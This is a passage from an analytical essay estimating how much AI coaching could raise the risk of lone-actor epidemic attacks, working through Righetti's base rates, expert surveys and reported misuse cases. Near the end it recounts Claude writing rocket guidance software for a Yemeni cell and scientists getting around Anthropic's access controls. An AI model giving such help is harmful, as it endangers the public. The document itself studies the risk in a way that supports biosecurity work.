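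Righetti nevertheless expects this method to give too low a figure, because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who act without one. The median result is 0.1 attempts a year, but the mean is 0.46 because a few simulations produce very high rates. The mean is the right figure for the expected number of attempts. It comes to 0.0022 per million person-years, almost the same as the rates from Hadshar's review and the presidential plots. With uncertainties this large, the close agreement is partly luck, but none of the three estimates suggests a high rate.

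### What specialists guessed

Williams and colleagues also asked survey respondents what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Typical answers were about 1 in 100,000 for people with expert training and 1 in 10 million for non-experts. At those rates, one or two people with the doctorate and two graduates would start work on such a weapon this year.

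Some respondents gave much higher answers, including two equivalent to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 150 new plotters every year among the world's 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and the money for an attempt, and 20,000 among graduates. Righetti calls such numbers absurd, suspects that some people misread the question, and uses the survey only as an upper limit. This seems right, because people have little feel for differences between very small probabilities, and someone who meant "hardly anyone" could have written 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000.

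The experts' record on other questions doesn't show whether they would overestimate or underestimate the number of would-be mass murderers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the same experts predicted AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, and testing then found that it already had. But experts and superforecasters asked about the 2025 laboratory trial expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

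### The adopted rates

Righetti gives more weight to the incidents than to the survey and estimates a separate rate for each group. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives the estimated number of willing people.

| Group | People with the money | Rate per million person-years (90% range) | Willing people per year | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.045 | 1 |
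| Graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 | 15 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 | 50 |
| Total | about 220 million | | about 2.6 | about 65 |

Three-quarters of these people belong to the group with the least education, for which there is the least evidence.

The rate for people with the doctorate is ten times the rate for graduates, which is the opposite of Amodei's suggestion that skilled people are less likely to want mass death. Righetti's two main reasons are that people with the relevant training are more aware that a biological attack is possible and have a better chance of success. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. Both reasons are plausible, but neither comes from data. Bruce Ivins, the one case cited in support, worked with a non-contagious agent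 and probably didn't want mass death.

All of these rates are high by the standards of the comparisons above. The rate for people with the doctorate is about the same as the rate of murder-suicide among pilots and the Western rate of terrorist attacks of every kind. The rate for graduates is twice the rate of public mass shootings among American adults. Yet Righetti expects epidemic attempts to be more than ten times rarer than either pilot murder-suicides or mass shootings. Definitions may explain part of this gap, though nobody knows how much. Someone could count as willing and still give up in the sixth week, while the data on shootings leave out everyone who planned one and stopped.

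Errors in the report may explain more of it. The main text gives the rate of plots against presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which is roughly 30 times too high. The appendix correctly gives one per 400 million, since 175 million adults over 79 years make almost 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that time are about one per 430 million.

The main text also divides two relevant biological cases in 30 years by 200 million person-years, which gives a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be 0.003 per million.

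Righetti adopts a rate of 0.03 for graduates, which is about the geometric mean of the two incident-based figures in the main text, 0.01 and 0.1. If Righetti based the rate on those figures, correcting them would lower it to about 0.003.

A larger discrepancy supports the same conclusion. In the appendix, Righetti averages the incident and belief methods and estimates that a person's annual chance of becoming willing is 1 in 1 billion, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. That is 0.001 per million, one-thirtieth of the main text's rate for graduates, and Righetti doesn't explain the difference. (The appendix also says that this rate implies one attempt every 25 years among 20 million people, but the correct interval is 50 years.) The appendix's rate implies that about 0.2 of the 220 million people with the money would become willing each year, or five or six in 25 years instead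 of 65.

### Where 65 people could be

The public record contains no clear case of a lone actor who spent a month or more trying to cause an epidemic, whereas the adopted rates imply 65 in a generation. The Maryland database lists only 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin, and that count covers a longer period and includes people with any aim. Several experts told Righetti that attempts at epidemic terrorism might be "once-in-a-generation" events.

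There are three possible explanations: most attempts never become public, most people give up before anyone notices, or the rates are too high.

Some attempts certainly go unrecorded. American state and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent. Some specialists thought that at least ten Americans a year intended to use ricin, more than 30 times the public figure of about one incident every three years. If the same ratio held for epidemic attempts, 65 willing people would produce about two public cases. The chance of seeing none would then be about 11%, so an absence of public cases would not rule out the adopted rates.

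These estimates would be implausible if willing people were much more likely to become publicly known. If one in ten did, we would expect six or seven known cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 700. For that chance to be at least 5%, no more than about one in 22 could become known. The ricin comparison gives a rate that low, but it rests on some specialists' impressions and concerns intending an attack, which is more common than spending a month working on one.

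Such secrecy would be more believable if most people gave up early. By Righetti's estimates of persistence, about 21 of the 65 would still be trying after three months, 10 after six months and 5 after a year. Someone who reads and plans at home for five weeks and then loses interest may leave no evidence. The five who lasted a year would make the most visible attempts, and it would not be very surprising if all five had escaped public notice. But if this is why the attempts went unnoticed, most of the 65 posed little threat, because people who stop that early almost never succeed.

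People who abandoned a plot should also have left some traces. In 12 of the 32 abandoned plots that Binder found, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. At that rate, about 20 of the 55 or so people who stopped within six months would have done the same. Police usually search an attacker's home and computers, and in at least a few cases they should have found signs of the earlier project. Binder's proportion probably overstates how often people switch, since a later attack is one of the ways an abandoned plot becomes known. Still, it would be strange for so many people to switch from trying to cause an epidemic to planning an attack with guns or bombs without one well-documented example.

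The simplest explanation is that the rates are too high, and the errors in their derivation are a separate reason to think so. Dividing them all by ten would leave six or seven willing people in 25 years. Even if 40% of them became publicly known, there would be a reasonable chance of having seen none. Some willing people probably keep their plans secret or quit early, so a true figure between the two estimates, 0.2 and 2.6 a year, would fit the record. The lower part of that range requires fewer special assumptions.

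Righetti thinks public research will do little to narrow the uncertainty, but that governments with private information might do better. AI companies also have private information in their users' conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for biological research that could have supported weapons development. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz cautions that such research can serve civilian, defensive or offensive purposes. Some of the scientists had hidden their identity or location to get access, which Koblentz said could indicate a secret weapons programme, or only that researchers in blocked countries wanted the best tools.

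According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld names partly because it was uncertain what the researchers wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. None of the five should count as a willing lone actor. Even a company that can read users' conversations may be unable to tell what they intend.

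### What an empty record can show

Steph Batalis told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." A short calculation shows how much we can learn from the rarity of attacks by trained people.

Suppose that 150,000 people with the doctorate have been at risk of becoming willing for 25 years. That is 3.75 million person-years, with no known attempt to cause an epidemic. If attempts happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T person-years is e^(−rT). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of an empty record is the 95% upper bound:

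r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ 3.75 million ≈ 0.8 per million person-years

So, assuming that attempts become known, the record is good evidence that fewer than about one in a million of these people become willing each year. That supports Batalis and counts against the survey, because if the survey's typical answer for experts, 1 in 100,000, were right, there would have been about 37 attempts.

But the group is too small for the absence of known attempts to show whether the rate is 0.3, 0.03 or practically zero. At Righetti's rate of 0.3, we would expect only one attempt in the whole period, with a 32% chance of seeing none. The true bound is a little higher because the group was smaller in the past, and it would rise to 8 per million if only one attempt in ten became known.

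A single case would change the estimate a great deal. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters and we counted them as an epidemic attempt, the best estimate would be one in 3.75 million, or 0.27 per million, with a 95% range of 0.007 to 1.5 per million. That best estimate is very close to the rate Righetti adopts. But the letters don't meet the definition used here, and without them the only evidence that people with doctorates are more dangerous than other people is survey answers and the arguments about awareness and success.

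The same calculation is much more informative for the larger groups. Graduates have accumulated about 500 million person-years since 2001. If no graduate has made a known attempt, and attempts usually become known, the upper bound is 0.006 per million, a fifth of the rate adopted for graduates. For the 200 million others, the upper bound is 0.0006 per million, about one-seventeenth of the rate adopted for them. The doubts about secrecy still apply, but the lack of cases is far more surprising in groups this large than among 150,000 specialists.

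This matters for the claim about AI because most of the people who would gain skill are in the larger groups. Batalis's observation about trained biologists provides little direct evidence about them. The larger groups have no recorded cases either, but some of their members may never have tried because they knew they would fail, so making success easier could increase the share who try.

### Waves and imitation

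The upper bound also assumes that one attempt doesn't make another more likely, which is often untrue of terrorism. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. Righetti suggests that heavy coverage of a dangerous new virus could inspire several biological attempts at once.

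An empty record is weaker evidence of a low attempt rate if attempts come in clusters. Suppose each initial attempt inspires two more within a few months. The calculation for people with the doctorate then gives an upper bound of 0.8 clusters per million person-years, or 2.4 attempts, because each cluster contains three. A quarter-century without attempts might also be the period before the first cluster.

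Covid-19 showed the whole world what a contagious disease can do, but it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. This is the best natural test so far, and the result is mildly reassuring. Lone actors may respond differently, however, and a successful deliberate attack would probably attract more imitators than a natural pandemic did. The jihadist wave roughly tripled the number of attacks, which is less than the twelvefold difference between the two estimates of how many people are willing.

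AI could change the rate, though *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is less confident that AI will increase the number of attempts than that it will increase the share that succeed. In the scenario where AI coaches novices successfully, Righetti doubles the rate for graduates to 0.06 per million and the rate for others to 0.02, but leaves the rate for people with the doctorate unchanged. No data support a doubling over any other figure, and the true increase would depend on how many people the difficulty of an attack has discouraged.

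## Multiplying ability by willingness: a worked estimate

Righetti multiplies each group's estimated ability by its estimated willingness, first for a baseline without further help from AI and then for a scenario in which AI successfully coaches novices.

That scenario describes a possible AI system that nobody has tested. The system raises graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges would rate as satisfactory.

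### The pool today and with an AI coach

The table multiplies the central values for each group. In both cases, the operational success rate is 65% for people with the doctorate and 26% for everyone else. The summary of Righetti's report mislabels such rates as the share of people stopped. Righetti did not publish the totals, which come from this arithmetic.

| Group (people with the money) | Case | Could do the laboratory work | Able | Become willing, per million a year | Able and willing, per 1,000 years |
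|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology (150,000) | Baseline | 20% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 5.85 |
| | With AI | 40% | 39,000 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Graduates (20 million) | Baseline | 1% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 1.56 |
| | With AI | 11% | 572,000 | 0.06 | 34.3 |
| Others (200 million) | Baseline | 0.05% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| | With AI | 1% | 520,000 | 0.02 | 10.4 |
| Total | Baseline | | 97,500 | | 7.67 |
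| | With AI | | 1,131,000 | | 56.4 |

In the baseline, about 0.008 people a year are both able and willing, or one every 130 years. With AI, the figure is about 0.056 a year, or one every 18 years. The success rates already allow for people who give up or get caught, so these are also the expected numbers of successful releases.

People with the doctorate make up 76% of the baseline total but only 21% of the total with AI, even though their number doubles. Most of today's risk therefore comes from people with specialist training, while almost nine-tenths of the increase comes from people without it. The number of able people grows nearly twelvefold, but the number who are also willing grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able belong to groups that Righetti considers much less willing than trained biologists.

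### From a release to an epidemic

A release does not always start an epidemic. Righetti puts the chance at 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%, by combining three judgements:

- a 40% chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic if someone released it;
- a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus;
- an 80% chance that it would then spread despite countermeasures.

These multiply to 16%, which the report rounds up. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, because it relies on private conversations with experts and the report withholds the details as too sensitive. Survey respondents split into two camps over whether a suitable virus is already known, and Righetti gave their answers little weight.

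The model uses an average of 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic starts, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. This figure comes from records of natural epidemics, which are plentiful but include a few extreme disasters. Most of the averages Righetti compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowers them to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

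The published results come from 100,000 simulations, which draw each input at random from its range. The ranges below cover 90% of the simulations.

| Published result | Baseline | With AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

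The expected 14,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no epidemic attack, and in the remaining year millions of people might die.

The published figures for expected deaths also look too low. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance gives about 26,000, both nearly twice the published figures. This is probably because the published figures are medians of the simulations, and a small chance of an enormous death toll raises the mean far more than the median.

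Expected deaths should be calculated as a mean. If the baseline results follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors) with the published range, the mean is about 9,000 deaths a year. Taking the mean in the same way raises the yearly chance of an epidemic attack from 0.15% to about 0.4%. But some of this extra risk comes from simulations with very high rates of willingness, and the record of past attempts is evidence against those rates.

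Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the scenario at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure of $8.75 million per life. The report concludes that the baseline risk is a far smaller problem than other public health priorities. An AI system that met the scenario's conditions would justify targeted safeguards, but not measures that gave up AI's medical benefits.

A more severe scenario adds an AI system that helps find new viruses capable of causing epidemics. It assumes that the number of able people stays the same, but that a release would be more likely to spread (30% instead of 20%) and would kill four times as many people on average. Expected deaths then rise to 52,000 a year.

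### Which assumptions matter most

We can change one assumption at a time and repeat the multiplication. The next table does this for the number of successful releases.

| Assumption | Baseline: one release every | With AI: one release every | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 130 years | 18 years | 7.4-fold |
| AI does not affect willingness | 130 years | 29 years | 4.4-fold |
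| Willingness outside the doctorate group is 1 in a billion, doubling with AI | 170 years | 72 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same, and people with the doctorate are also at 1 in a billion | 10,000 years | 450 years | 23-fold |
| AI helps only as much as the 2025 trial suggests | 130 years | 120 years | 1.07-fold |

Without the assumption that AI doubles willingness, the increase is much smaller, but the pool still grows more than fourfold. The scenario therefore does not depend on AI changing anyone's motives.

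If everyone without the doctorate has the lower rate in the appendix to Righetti's report, 1 in a billion, then trained biologists account for almost all of the baseline. AI only doubles the number of able people among them, so it cannot raise the total by much.

Applying the same low rate to trained biologists produces the largest increase in the table, but the risk with AI is still lower than the risk without AI on Righetti's central values. This version is closest to Amodei's argument, because skilled people are no longer unusually willing and most of the danger comes from giving skill to others. The size of an increase is a poor guide to danger, since a 23-fold rise to one release every 450 years leaves a lower risk than a twofold rise to one every 72 years.

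The last row assumes that graduates and others get the 1.3-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated, specialists gain nothing, and willingness stays the same. Under these assumptions, the number of releases rises by only 7%. Newer models probably help more, but most of the difference between a 7% increase and a sevenfold one comes from assumptions about AI systems that no trial has tested.

The rate of operational success could also change the result greatly. Righetti holds it constant because two effects should roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but those who succeeded in the laboratory only because of AI would be less exceptional than those who succeed without it. Nobody has measured either effect. The report's range for people without the doctorate is 10% to 70%. If people with an AI coach had a 10% success rate, the scenario would produce one release every 35 years, compared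 with one every 8 years at 70%.

### When skill and willingness rise together

Righetti also simulates changes in graduates' skill and willingness. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The combined effect is so large because the two rates multiply, so raising either one adds more risk when the other is high. AI could raise both. A laboratory trial would measure only the change in ability, so an estimate based on trials alone could be much too low.

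The figure of 100,000 deaths is more useful as an illustration of this interaction than as an estimate of what is likely. At a rate of one in a million, about 500 graduates would have begun serious attempts since 2001, but the public record contains no clear case.

The number of people who want to carry out an attack also caps the pool, however well AI coaches them. At Righetti's main rates, the cap is about 2.6 people a year, or 5.2 if AI doubles willingness outside the doctorate group. The scenario is far below that cap because only about 1% of willing people would succeed.

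If the rate is 1 in a billion for everyone and AI leaves it unchanged, the ceiling is 0.22 people a year. If each release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, 2.6 releases a year would mean an epidemic about every two years, and 0.22 would mean one about every 23 years. Uncertainty about willingness therefore matters more as AI improves. If nearly everyone could succeed, the number of attacks would depend almost entirely on how many people wanted to try, which is the number researchers know least about.

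### Limits of multiplying probabilities

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on how to decide when AI capabilities become dangerous, similarly multiplies the number of attacks by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm it would do. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step, but notes that the result is too low if attackers have more than one way past an obstacle. In a hypothetical case with two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, someone who could try both would have a 19% chance of getting past.

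The same paper observes that even a very large gain in information may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical steps remain very difficult. This is true of any one attacker. If someone's chance is one in 100,000, a tenfold increase from AI raises it only to one in 10,000. But the expected number of successes also rises tenfold, so the small chance for each person is reassuring only if few people are willing to try.

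The product is also too low if forecasters forget that people who pass the early steps are probably more capable than average. Righetti warned reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate that could differ from the product of their inputs.

### What the reviewers concluded

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate in March and April 2025. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, and Kathleen Vogel, who stresses the social conditions that weapons programmes need. Each reviewer read a draft of the reasoning, gave a range for every input, and saw what the model calculated from those ranges. They then made an overall estimate, which they could revise after seeing a summary of the group's answers.

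| Estimate | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, with AI | Expected deaths, baseline | Expected deaths, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The experts expected AI to have a smaller effect than Righetti did. In their median estimate, AI would raise the number of able people from 75,000 to 350,000, or about fivefold, compared with Righetti's elevenfold. They estimated that it would triple the chance of an epidemic attack and raise expected deaths by less than half.

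The similar medians are weak evidence that the estimate is right. The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers before giving their own, and the experts were a convenience sample, although Righetti tried to include people with different views. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. The groups' ranges also widened at each stage, from roughly a factor of ten for the number of able people to a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

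In their written comments, the reviewers disagreed mainly about whether people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalize. Four thought they are, and two argued the opposite. If people with the doctorate were only as willing as Righetti assumes graduates are, the baseline would fall to one release every 420 years, but the rate in the scenario would still be one every 22 years, so AI would raise the risk 19-fold. Another reviewer rejected the link between laboratory skill and operational competence, writing that the person who handles the science "may be terrible at operational security issues."

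The larger survey, of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, is a more independent check because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median estimate of about 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, rising to about 2% under the conditions closest to the AI scenario. Both figures are about twice Righetti's, perhaps partly because they include laboratory accidents, but the proportional increase is almost the same.

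The two sources still overlap. Righetti used the survey's answers to help set the success rates, and the five superforecasters who reviewed the model had already taken part in the survey. Both sources could easily contain the same mistakes, especially about how much AI helps novices.

### Whether the lone actor is the right focus

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, object to the choice of scenario. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), they argue that AI companies and their advisers focus too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined."

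Hersman and Nelson argue that testing whether an AI model helps with contagious viruses cannot show whether it would help with chemical weapons, explosives or non-contagious biological agents, because these all require different work. They also argue that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that a safety system that reacts only to pandemic threats would miss this warning sign. They want governments and companies to share what they know, because governments have classified intelligence about possible attackers and companies have data on suspicious users.

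Righetti's report is designed to cover only one pathway and presents the result as a lower bound on the total, which partly answers this objection. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but it does not answer the complaint about priorities, because calling the number a lower bound does not lead anyone to study the other pathways.

The estimate also assumes no safeguards, so if a company's safeguards work, its model adds less risk than the scenario implies. The result can therefore overstate what lone actors could do with the protected models that most people use, though it can still understate the risk from all biological threats.

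Hadshar's review of past cases implies that about one group every 20 years would have pursued a pandemic agent if it could. On this rough estimate, if one in six of those groups succeeded, groups would cause about as many releases as all the lone actors in the baseline.

The one-in-six rate is an assumption, and the evidence for any particular rate is poor. The experts consulted by Rose and colleagues gave "somewhat capable groups" a 40% to 50% chance of success, which would make groups the larger threat. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures are evidence for a lower rate.

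A model of isolated individuals also leaves out how groups learn. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines how wars spread practical knowledge, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past defences. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more, though the attacks had begun to rise before those reports. The paper argues that such transfers are likely to make catastrophic terrorism more successful but unlikely to make attempts more frequent, and says these judgements concern the direction of change, not its size. The skills transferred so far have come from people, not AI, and using drones is very different from working with biological agents, so the example is better evidence that wars spread skills than it is for a forecast about epidemics.

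In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the Substack writer almauroni is skeptical about both ability and willingness. He doubts that an untrained loner could turn AI's advice into a working weapon, because obtaining a suitable strain and releasing it would remain major obstacles. He also sees little reason for states to use AI to design new agents when older ones would serve them. And he challenges people who worry about terrorist groups to name one that has such ambitions today.

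Al-Qaeda's senior figures still call for weapons of mass destruction, but its known biological work involved agents that do not spread from person to person. Any estimate for groups would therefore need to treat wanting a weapon of mass destruction separately from wanting a contagious one.

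## Whether willing people would turn to biology

The worked estimate assumes that a certain number of people per million begin a serious biological attempt each year. Most of them would start with a grievance, a cause or a wish to kill many people, and choose a weapon later. AI could therefore increase the number of biological attempts without making anyone more hateful, if it led more people with such motives to see a pathogen as their best option. If they kept choosing guns, vehicles and bombs, a large gain in biological skill would matter much less.

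### Why most attackers choose something else

The Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks around the world, lists more than 200,000 events between 1970 and 2019. Only 38 of them, fewer than one in 5,000, involved biological weapons. The difficulty of biological attacks explains part of this rarity, but probably not all of it, because terrorists have rarely used even the cruder agents.

Familiar weapons are quick and fairly predictable, and they let an attacker choose the victims and see the result at once. A biological project takes months, can fail without any obvious sign, and may harm people the attacker never meant to reach. It also attracts little attention if nobody realizes an attack has happened, as with the Rajneeshees.

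Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson studied lone actors' use of unconventional weapons and found that these actors tend to choose simple plots. People who use chemical or biological agents because of a personal grudge have most often targeted particular individuals. Righetti estimates that about two-thirds of the people who spend a month on a biological attack would give up before the third month, and throughout that time they could switch to something easier. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and many scientists, killed people with chemical weapons after its biological attacks failed.

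Whether AI would change an attacker's choice depends on how many deaths the attacker wants. In this invented example, AI makes a biological attack ten times as likely to succeed:

| Attacker's minimum aim | Chance with a familiar weapon | Chance with biology, no AI | Chance with biology and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0% | 1% | 10% |

AI does not change the choice of weapon for someone who would be satisfied with ten deaths, because the familiar weapon still works best for that purpose. It also does not change the choice for someone who would accept nothing less than 10,000 deaths, who has to use biology with or without AI, but it does make that person more dangerous.

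AI changes the decision for people between these two, who would like to kill thousands but won't spend a year on a 1% chance of success. Without AI, they settle for a smaller attack or do nothing. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine attackers, may have been such a person. Nobody has measured how many others there are, and that number largely determines how many more people AI would make willing to attempt a biological attack.

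The example also leaves out AI's help with other weapons. Former members of Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Juelich that they had used AI to design explosives. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In two of them, people worked on rockets, missiles or armed drones. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

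If AI raised the familiar weapon's chance of success from 50% to 80%, biology would be even less attractive to anyone with a modest aim. AI would draw such people toward biology only if it made biology easier relative to the alternatives, and a gain in biological skill alone might not do that.

### Whether easier means create intent

The reply to these doubts is that intent depends partly on what seems possible. People seldom plan things they believe they cannot do. Someone who hates humanity but thinks only a state laboratory could make a biological weapon has no plan to make one, and would not appear in any count of willing people. If a chatbot made the project seem feasible, that person might become willing without any other change in beliefs or feelings. Righetti's AI scenario allows for this by doubling willingness outside the doctorate group.

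Violent groups sometimes adopt a new weapon very quickly, as Mexican cartels did with drones. But the cartels were already killing people, and a drone, like other familiar weapons, lets its operator aim it and see the result. The example shows that a practical new weapon can change how violent people attack. It is much weaker evidence that an easier method of attack could make someone want to cause mass death, or choose a weapon that nobody can aim.

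The time an attack takes to prepare may matter as much as the skill it requires. By Righetti's figures, 32% of people who have already spent a month trying would last three months, and 8% would last a year. If AI cut the work needed from a year to three months, four times as many people would therefore still be trying when success became possible, even if their motives and patience stayed the same.

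The difficulty people expect in carrying out an attack deters them, and their expectations may be wrong. In the 2025 laboratory trial, confidence in AI fell among participants who used it and rose among those who did not. If would-be attackers reacted the same way, AI's reputation would attract more people than AI could help, and many of them would quit soon after starting.

Attempts would then rise faster than successes, but the danger could still grow. If five times as many people tried and their average chance of success fell by half, there would be two and a half times as many successful attacks. The extra failures would also give the police more chances to notice what was happening.

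Publicity could change how people see biological weapons even if the technology does not improve, as American alarm apparently did for al-Qaeda. Company executives and heads of intelligence agencies now warn about AI and biology, and their warnings reach a far larger audience than the earlier American ones did. Such warnings have been common since about 2023, with no publicly known rise in attempts to cause an epidemic. This is only mildly reassuring, because plots can take years to come to light.

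### COVID-19 and terrorist interest

The COVID-19 pandemic publicized biological weapons more than any official warning could. It killed more than a million people in the United States alone and forced the US Navy to evacuate most of the crew of an aircraft carrier. If seeing what a disease can do were enough to make people want to use one as a weapon, interest in biological weapons should have risen after 2020.

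There is little sign that the COVID-19 pandemic drew more people to biological weapons. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State do not seem to have become more interested in them. In the University of Maryland's data, which run to 2024, every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 involved a toxin, so the data include no attempt with a contagious agent in the first years after the pandemic began.

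One likely reason is that the pandemic also showed how little control an attacker would have over a disease's spread. The virus caused major outbreaks in almost every country and infected people of every religion and political belief. A group fighting for a particular nation or faith could see that a similar weapon would kill many of its own supporters. An apocalyptic cult, or a group like R.I.S.E. that wanted to kill most of humanity, might instead have concluded that such a weapon suited its aims. Such groups are rare, and decades might pass before a future movement sees the pandemic as proof of what a disease can do and takes an interest in biological weapons.

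COVID-19 is an incomplete test of the claim about AI. The pandemic showed vividly how much harm a contagious disease can do, but it did not make an attack much easier for an untrained person. AI might make one easier, so people would have both a recent example of the harm and a reason to think they could cause it. The lack of a response after 2020 is fairly good evidence that knowing about the harm is not enough to lead established terrorist groups to seek contagious weapons. It is weaker evidence about isolated people who want everyone dead, because they have no supporters to protect and their interest is much harder to observe.

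### What people did with AI in 2025 and 2026

Reports of real misuse have become more common, but they include both curiosity and attack planning. Some people ask about a weapon out of curiosity, without a target or a plan. Others are choosing a target, preparing materials or working out a method for an attack. Intent is also separate from capability, since someone with a detailed plan may have no chance of carrying it out, and someone with the skill may have no wish to hurt anyone.

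The clearest evidence of planning comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The paper focuses on AI's role in preparing attacks and leaves out its widespread use for propaganda. In one recent case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager used AI to plan it.

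Police say the Montreal suspect had an extremist motive and used AI to help plan an attack on a school, a far smaller aim than causing an epidemic. The total of eleven is a minimum because it includes only plots that became known. It also cannot show how many of those plots would have happened without AI. The Palm Springs bomber, for example, seems to have been testing explosives for years before he asked an AI application about them.

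Intelligence agencies can see cases that researchers cannot. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, mentioned would-be terrorists trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*. A year later he reported that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

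McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, though he said this had not yet happened, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He worried that without effective guardrails "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift in the AI era", which is very close to the claim that AI will give skill to people who already want to carry out such attacks.

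McCallum supported his forecast about biology with evidence about other kinds of attack. His statement that the feared outcome has not occurred is still some evidence, because he can see secret investigations and, as he was announcing a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, he had good reason to mention a biological case if he could. But he might have kept a current investigation secret, and MI5 knows much more about Britain than about other countries. He also gave no figures, so the speech cannot show how many people have considered biology and rejected it.

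The biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report are almost the reverse of the Montreal case, because they involve skilled people with no proven wish to do harm. All five concern working scientists who got around Anthropic's access controls, and several had links to a state. Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm" and does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

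Claude's help ranged from clerical work to real scientific assistance. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safety filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. This is evidence that AI can save trained scientists a good deal of time, but not that a beginner could do the same work in a laboratory.

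For its report, Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In response to the report, Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, told The New York Times that AI companies should deny access to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. He was concerned about state programmes, which are not part of the pool of lone actors.

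Some press coverage overstated the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the scientists as using the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not say. Counting cases from such headlines would add five people to the pool, but the evidence supports adding none.

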